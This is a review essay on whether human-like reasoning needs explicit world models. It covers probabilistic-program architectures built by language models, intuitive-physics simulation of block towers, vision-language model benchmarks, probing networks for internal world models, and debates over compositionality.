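P(answer | problem, all knowledge) ≈ P(answer | small ad hoc model)

The approximation is good only if the small model contains the right things. In the 2025 prototype, the language model Llama-3.1-70B builds the small model in stages. One test problem included the remark that Kay had pulled a shoulder muscle in the first match of a tug-of-war tournament.

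1. Parsing: the language model turns the remark into a line of code containing `pulled_muscle_in_shoulder_in_match({athlete: 'kay', match: 1})`. The function has a name but no definition yet.
2. Recall of background knowledge: the language model writes down relevant facts in ordinary English, for example that such injuries are rare and weaken an athlete in later matches.
3. Dependency graph: it lists which quantities depend on which. Here an athlete's pull depends on strength, effort and any earlier injury.
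4. Program synthesis: it writes a complete program in WebPPL, another probabilistic programming language. In this program an athlete has a 5% chance of pulling a muscle in any match, and an injured athlete pulls with 70% of the usual force from then on.
5. Inference: WebPPL answers the questions by rejection sampling, as Church does.

The 2023 system translated sentences into an existing world model. This system translates the sentences first, then writes a world model in which the translations make sense. According to the theory, the mind picks the most useful of several candidate models, weighing expected accuracy against the effort of using them. In the simpler prototype, the language model scores eight candidate versions of the background knowledge and dependency graph, and the system then accepts the first program that runs, without checking whether it is a good model of the sport.

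### Three experiments with made-up tournaments

To test the architecture, Wong and colleagues wrote short descriptions of tournaments in tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. Each description came with eight questions about how strong the athletes were, how hard they had tried or how well they had shot in a particular round, and who would win a new match. People answered each question with five clicks on a scale, so they could show uncertainty by spreading the clicks out.

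In the first experiment, 78 people read detailed explanations of how each sport worked. In the second, 80 people read vaguer ones and had to fill in the rest themselves. For the third, the researchers asked a separate group of 20 people to invent facts that would change their predictions, such as Ness having taken an energy drink. Another 20 people then judged nine tug-of-war and canoe tournaments with one of these facts added to each.

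The researchers compared the architecture with Llama-3.1-70B alone, which answered either directly or after writing out its reasoning (chain of thought). They also wrote a program by hand for each sport, but could use these only in the first two experiments because the programs could not incorporate the added facts.

They measured the match with people in two ways. R² shows how closely a system's average answers rise and fall with people's average answers, with 1 as a perfect match. The Wasserstein distance compares the whole spread of answers by measuring how far one set of clicks would have to move to become the other, so lower is better. On both measures, the architecture generally matched people about as well as one random half of the participants matched the other half. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues,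 2026) reports that the architecture's overall R² with people on the sports problems was 0.769.

The architecture's advantage over the language model alone was largest in the third experiment, where participants had added new facts. It was larger in canoe racing than in tug-of-war, although the two sports work in nearly the same way. One possible reason is that psychologists have published many tug-of-war problems, which may have been in Llama's training data. The architecture had no clear advantage in biathlon. Wong and colleagues suggest this is because participants didn't know the sport well, which is plausible but untested.

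The language model's errors fit the argument for explicit conditioning. It tended to overreact to upsets, so that after one surprising loss it might rate a frequent winner below the usual loser. But the probabilistic programs did not match people exactly. Their answers were smoother and less certain, while people's bunched around a few values. The language model's answers also bunched, but often around the wrong values.

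Several limits weaken the result. The human data were noisy, so matching people as well as they match one another is a fairly low bar. The third experiment, which gave the strongest result, used 20 judges and nine added facts that the researchers had selected from 81. The architecture also copied the example programs in its prompt too closely. It could rearrange familiar parts but had trouble producing new ones. Its programs often failed to represent that an injury affects only later matches until the researchers supplied code for time order, so people were still writing parts of the world model by hand. The comparison with the language model alone was also uneven, because the architecture received complete example programs for other sports, while the language model received only the participants' instructions and the problem.

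### Stronger language models

The 2025 experiments did not include a reasoning model, a language model trained to work through problems at length before answering. Wong and colleagues expected such models to do better on these problems, but also to write better programs if they replaced Llama inside the architecture. Several studies from 2026 are relevant to this question, but none directly compares a reasoning model working alone with the architecture.

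The closest work is by Zhang and colleagues, who used probabilistic programs to produce training data. A language model generated thousands of situations and a program for each, and running the programs gave a probability for every possible answer. The researchers then trained Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model than the one in the 2025 experiments, to give those probabilities directly. On sports problems whose patterns of results were not in its training data, its R² with human judgments rose from 0.509 to 0.775, about the same as the architecture's 0.769.

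This result counts against any claim that people's answers can come only from running an explicit model. The trained network matched people equally well without writing a program or running a simulation when it answered. The result also weakens the assumption that reasoning is too varied to learn as a set of reusable patterns, at least within one family of problems. But the network had learned from programs built on structured models. With ordinary training alone, its answers were far from human-like.

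Zhang and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did worse than the untrained Llama-3-8B. That result is weak evidence of how closely Gemini resembles people, because they scored its answers against those of the synthesized programs rather than human judgments.

Extended reasoning seems to help language models combine evidence. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models on a game with four buttons, one of which showed red 90% of the time while the others showed red half the time. Players pressed buttons to gather evidence and then named the biased one. People succeeded in about 61% of games, and the best possible strategy succeeds in 67.8%. With extended reasoning, several models drew conclusions from their evidence at least as well as people did, but they were worse than people at choosing which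 button to press. Church also draws conclusions from evidence after a `condition`, so a reasoning model might well avoid Llama's overreactions to upsets.

Reasoning correctly is different from reasoning as people do. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) compares reasoning models with people on 210 everyday inferences, each judged by at least 25 people. The models' answers did not match the distribution of human answers and varied less.

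Better language models have also made it easier to produce symbolic models without writing each one by hand. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers to puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. They gave a language model the correct program for a puzzle and one person's wrong answer, and asked it to change a few lines. They kept the changed program only if it produced exactly that wrong answer. They found such programs for 49% of the human errors they studied. On puzzles with hand-written solutions, the programs for wrong answers were 19% shorter than the correct ones, compared with 5% shorter when they used the same procedure for right answers. People apparently often settle for a simpler rule, which fits the idea that they reason with small models.

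But the method also reproduced about half of the errors made by reasoning models, which are neural networks not built to run such programs. A program can therefore match someone's answers even if something else produced them. LeGris and colleagues don't claim that their programs describe how a person arrived at a rule. The model synthesis architecture, however, is meant to describe how the mind works, and a close match with people's judgments is not enough to show that it does.

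## Do human-like world models need structured simulation?

Tenenbaum's 2026 essay makes the general case for systems that build a structured model and reason inside it. The argument has four parts:

1. People reason about the world by running mental simulations.
2. They can do this before they have language, and so can animals that never acquire it.
3. Learning statistical patterns, from text or other data, does not reliably produce the same ability.
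4. Anyone who wants to build human-like intelligence should therefore start with an architecture for modelling the world and add language to it.

Tenenbaum presents the conclusion as a good bet, and concedes that this approach is much less developed than scaling up language models.

### Simulating a tower of blocks

The main evidence for mental simulation comes from judgments about falling blocks. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, proposed that people have an "intuitive physics engine" that works roughly like the software that moves objects in a video game. It represents each object's shape, position and mass, then computes what happens in many short time steps. Since people can't see exactly where everything is, the engine runs several times from slightly different starting points.

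In the first experiment, 13 people looked at 60 towers of ten blocks and rated how likely each was to fall. The researchers' program started each run by shifting the blocks at random, typically by about a fifth of a block's shorter side, and adding a force like a light tap. It then simulated gravity and counted the fallen blocks:

predicted instability = average over runs of (blocks that fell ÷ blocks in the tower)

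These predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with people's average ratings. When the researchers removed the random shifts and taps, so that the program computed what would really happen, the correlation fell to 0.64. One tower, for example, was balanced just well enough to stand, but people rated it among the least stable, and the program with random shifts also predicted that it would almost certainly fall.

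The researchers then changed the task, keeping the program's settings the same where possible. When people judged which way a tower would fall, their average answer was within 45 degrees of the program's for 89% of the towers. In another experiment, some blocks were ten times as heavy as others. The program's answers had a correlation of 0.80 with people's, compared with 0.63 for a version that ignored weight. In the most complicated task, people saw red and yellow blocks on a table, sometimes with obstacles along its edges, and judged which colour would mostly end up on the floor if something bumped the table. The correlation was 0.89, or 0.86 when an arrow showed the direction of the bump. A rival model that used only geometric features, such as the blocks' heights and positions, did worse in every experiment. Success across these tasks is stronger evidence than any single correlation,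 because a rule of thumb about tall towers would not also predict what happens to a bumped table.

Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Grounded physical language understanding with probabilistic programs and simulated worlds*, wrote 64 descriptions to replace the pictures of the table. In one, all the yellow stacks are tall and all the red stacks are short. The researchers asked 160 people to rate from 1 to 7 whether more red or more yellow blocks would fall, and got about 40 answers for each description.

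Their system used rational meaning construction. Codex translated each description into conditions on a program that generates random tables of blocks. The system drew ten tables that met the conditions, bumped each one in a physics simulator, and turned the results into a rating. The researchers compared its average ratings with people's, and did the same for Codex answering without a simulator. The table gives R²:

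| Descriptions | Codex with simulation | Codex alone | Codex alone, shown ten human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 16 easy | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| 24 moderate | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| 24 challenging | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The simulator helped most with descriptions that combined several ideas, such as number, position and height. But Codex is much weaker than the models available now, so the comparison doesn't show how a current language model would do on its own. The researchers also wrote the block world by hand. People did not always seem to simulate. When told that half the blocks were red and half yellow, they gave an exact answer, while the simulation only approximated it. On descriptions like that, Codex with ten human answers did better than the full system.

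### What a good fit shows

As with the model synthesis architecture, a close match with people's judgments doesn't settle whether the mind runs such a program. *Life and Understanding* questions what makes the physics engine brain-like, even if it emulates people, since its mechanics come from an existing software library. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* accepts that people's predictions match noisy simulations on many tasks, but points out that reasoning by rules might be just as general if the rules covered physical behaviour that recurs across many situations. The geometric model that Battaglia and colleagues outperformed was simpler than such a set of rules.

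In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) put the objection in terms of the vision scientist David Marr's levels of explanation. A bird's flight can be explained by aerodynamics, which describes why wings produce lift, or by how the bird's feathers and muscles work. In the same way, a theory of thinking can describe the problem a mind solves and its ideal solution (the computational level) or the steps the mind takes to approximate that solution (the algorithmic level). The physics engine might correctly describe the problem, which is to predict what objects will do under gravity given uncertainty about them, while the brain solves it with something more like a neural network.

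Tenenbaum gives two replies in the essay's notes. The first is that people and the program make the same mistakes, such as seeing a stable stack as unstable. This rules out the idea that people compute exact physics, but any method that allowed for uncertainty about the blocks' positions could make the same mistakes. The second is that brain scans have identified a candidate "physics network". The scans show where physical reasoning happens, but not whether those areas run simulations.

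### Before language

Human infants have expectations about objects long before they can talk. According to *Object geometry serves humans' intuitive physics of stability*, children as young as three months show some understanding that an unsupported object should fall. *Human's Intuitive Mental Models as a Source of Realistic Artificial Intelligence* describes how, by about six months, infants have different expectations for rigid objects, soft objects and liquids. For example, they expect a barrier to stop a solid object but not necessarily a liquid.

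Tenenbaum uses the mouse as his animal example. A mouse has no language and a brain about a thousand times smaller than a person's, yet it moves around and handles objects skilfully in places it has never been. People can outthink mice, but Tenenbaum observes that a good mousetrap is still hard to build.

This is good evidence that an animal can model its surroundings without language, but weaker evidence for Tenenbaum's further claim that brains are built from the start to construct such models. Infants can see many things fall in three months, and their understanding of collisions, support and containment keeps changing during the first year. According to a long-standing theory in developmental psychology, people learn rules from experience and apply them to similar-looking scenes without simulating them.

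Even if infants are born with structured models, machines need not develop in the same order. Griffiths and colleagues discuss this in terms of inductive biases, the assumptions that make a learner prefer some conclusions over others when the evidence fits many. People learn a language from an estimated 10 million to 100 million words, while large language models use trillions of tokens. Infants therefore have useful biases that an untrained network lacks.

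But a network can acquire biases through training. In meta-learning, it trains on many small learning problems so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. Researchers have used this method to give ordinary networks the same starting assumptions as a Bayesian model, which combines prior beliefs with evidence. So the infant evidence supports Tenenbaum most strongly on efficiency. A machine that began with the right assumptions might need far less data, but one without them might learn the same things given enough data or the right meta-learning.

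### Simple scenes that models get wrong

Tenenbaum's main evidence against learning world models from patterns is *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, by Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, first posted in 2023 and published in January 2025. The researchers gave psychology experiments to five vision-language models, which are language models that also take images. The strongest were OpenAI's GPT-4V and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

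Both models could usually name the colours of the blocks in photographs of wooden block towers. But when asked whether a tower was stable, GPT-4V did only slightly better than chance, and no other model was reliably better than chance. People were right just 65.6% of the time, so comparing the pattern of answers is more informative than comparing accuracy. GPT-4V's answers explained about 7% of the variation in people's judgments, whereas one person's answers typically explained about 35%.

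Another task tested counterfactual reasoning, which simulation should make easy. The models saw a picture of two balls and a gate and had to say whether ball B would have gone through the gate if ball A had not been there. GPT-4V gave the same answer every time. Fuyu, a small open model, did best but was still far from matching people. But GPT-4V and Fuyu came fairly close to human performance on another task, which asked how many blocks would fall if someone removed a particular block from a pile.

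These models are now old. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) trained newer ones on towers of two to four blocks to test whether a model learns more general physics by acting and receiving rewards than by copying correct answers. Their main model was Qwen3-VL, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

With both methods, the model did very well on the task it was trained on and poorly on others. After training to judge stability, it was right about 94% of the time when it learned from rewards and 97% when it learned by copying correct answers. On photographs of real towers, both figures fell to about 60%, below the human average. Versions trained to move the top block to the centre of a tower scored almost exactly 20 out of 20. When the block was on the floor beside the tower, they scored slightly below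 zero, even though they only had to move it further sideways.

This result counts against the simple idea that a little practice in the world will supply what text leaves out. But the practice was narrow. In most experiments the model took one action and never saw what happened next, and training changed only a small set of added connections. An older model in the study also learned more quickly to judge stability if it had first practised moving blocks, so the practice taught it something it could reuse. The largest model had 32 billion connections, so the study doesn't show how the strongest systems of late 2026 would do.

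Tenenbaum also points to how uneven the models' abilities are. In December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 100% on the AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics contest, but less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders. The essay cites no source for these figures, and the gap may come more from difficulty with pictures than from difficulty with reasoning. Huti, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026), who collected 701 visual problems from primary-school classrooms for *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, say that early school mathematics relies heavily on pictures. They call reasoning about spatial and relational structure a critical bottleneck for models that do very well on text. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) also calls visual reasoning a major bottleneck, and tests it with the Kangaroo contest for schoolchildren, giving the model each problem as a single image.

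Models still showed this weakness with pictures in the first half of 2026. The weakness is hard to use as evidence for a claim about text, because a model might reason well about a scene but fail to perceive it correctly.

### Looking inside the network

A more direct approach is to look for a world model in the network's internal activity. Researchers often do this with a probe, a simple program trained to predict some fact about the world from that activity.

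Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, used probes on two language models, BART and T5. Some of their texts described a series of actions on beakers of coloured liquid, such as pouring one into another. From the models' activity, probes could often identify what each beaker contained at that point in the text. When the researchers altered the activity to represent a different situation, the models' next sentences tended to fit that situation, which suggests that the models were using the information. The models had learned this from text alone, which is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the claim that text statistics cannot produce situation models, although the situations tested were very simple.

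Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, found much less coherence in networks trained on directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks nearly always proposed a legal next turn. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' routes, it included streets that do not exist and could not physically fit. The networks also became unreliable when detours forced them off their planned routes.

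In a sequel, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the orbits of planets. It predicted the planets' positions well, but when the researchers adapted it to predict the forces on them, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity. The network had relied on shortcuts that worked for orbits but not for the closely related problem of forces. Because these networks were specialised, the results show only that next-step prediction can succeed without a coherent world model, not that it always does.

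Probes can also mislead. In their 2026 study, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues could easily read a tower's stability from the model's activity even before they trained it, though the model often answered wrongly. They suspect that a few pixels along the middle of the image were enough to show whether the tower was stable. If so, the probe had found a property of the image. That would not meet Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's requirement that a learned world model contain information that can't be read just as simply from the input.

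In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that much of a concept's meaning lies in its role, or how it relates to other concepts. For example, part of what "bath" means is its connection with taps, water and overflowing, and a network could have those connections without having seen a bath. On this view, meaning depends on how internal states relate to one another, so the training objective alone can't show whether a network has it. This is a philosophical reason to take internal evidence seriously. A system trained only on text could therefore have a world model, but that model may be a poor one, because a network's concepts can also be related in the wrong way, as the streets were in the taxi networks.

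### Structure from design or from training

The case for building structure into machines used to rest on a supposed limit of neural networks. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is compositional, meaning people can freely recombine the parts of their thoughts. Anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A system that combines symbols by rules has this ability automatically, but the neural networks of the time did not reliably have it.

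Griffiths and colleagues argue that this is no longer a good reason to think that minds run on symbols. Modern language models can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to appear in their training data. About 67% of the sentences produced by GPT-2, an early model, had a grammatical structure that matched no sentence in its training data. Larger models can also pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Networks still have lapses, such as reacting unpredictably to a change in capitalisation, but people are not perfectly systematic either. Both people and language models judge the logic of an argument less accurately when its conclusion conflicts with knowledge about the world. In some experiments, networks trained by meta-learning matched people's mixture of rule-following and mistakes better than purely symbolic models did.

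Thomas Griffiths wrote a 2024 book on Bayesian models of cognition with Tenenbaum and Nick Chater. He and his colleagues still give symbolic models an important role, as descriptions of the problems that minds have to solve. They note that networks have shown these abilities only after training on material that symbolic systems produced, including language, computer code and mathematics. Networks trained on the amount of data a child gets do not yet have strong symbolic abilities. On this account, structure still matters a great deal, but a machine can acquire it from training data, without an engineer designing it into the architecture.

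Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, deny that networks have met the 1988 challenge. They re-examined a network that Brenden Lake, one of Griffiths's co-authors, built with Marco Baroni in 2023. The network was given a few examples of an invented language, in which words stood for coloured dots or operations on them, and had to translate new phrases. In one language with words for "twice" and "thrice", the network often confused the two and translated only 41% of the test phrases correctly.

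Woydt and colleagues also found that 179 of the 200 languages in the validation set used combinations of operations that had already appeared in training, apart from changes of label. High scores might therefore reflect memory of familiar patterns. This is a serious criticism of that experiment but much weaker evidence about neural networks in general, because the network was specialised and much smaller than a modern language model, and the 41% came from the language on which it did worst.

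Woydt and colleagues make the broader point that similar behaviour may come from different mechanisms. Critics raise the same objection against the physics engine. If good translations don't show that a network has compositional representations, then by the same reasoning, good predictions of people's judgments don't show that people run simulations.

Tenenbaum wants designers to build in only the general machinery for making world models, drawing inferences from them and choosing actions. A model synthesis architecture would then write its own world models. None of the evidence on compositionality tests whether that machinery works better when designers supply it or when training produces it.

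Yildirim and Paul (2024) take a middle position in *From task structures to world models*. They grant language models "instrumental knowledge", which a model gains by using next-word prediction as a tool, and distinguish it from the "worldly knowledge" that people have through structured models of their surroundings. They suggest that a language model could recover some worldly knowledge, but that how much depends on a trade-off between the resources needed to represent the world and the benefit for the tasks at hand. The taxi experiments fit this suggestion, since networks trained on random routes, which combine the city's streets in many more ways, recovered a better map than networks trained on the shortest routes.
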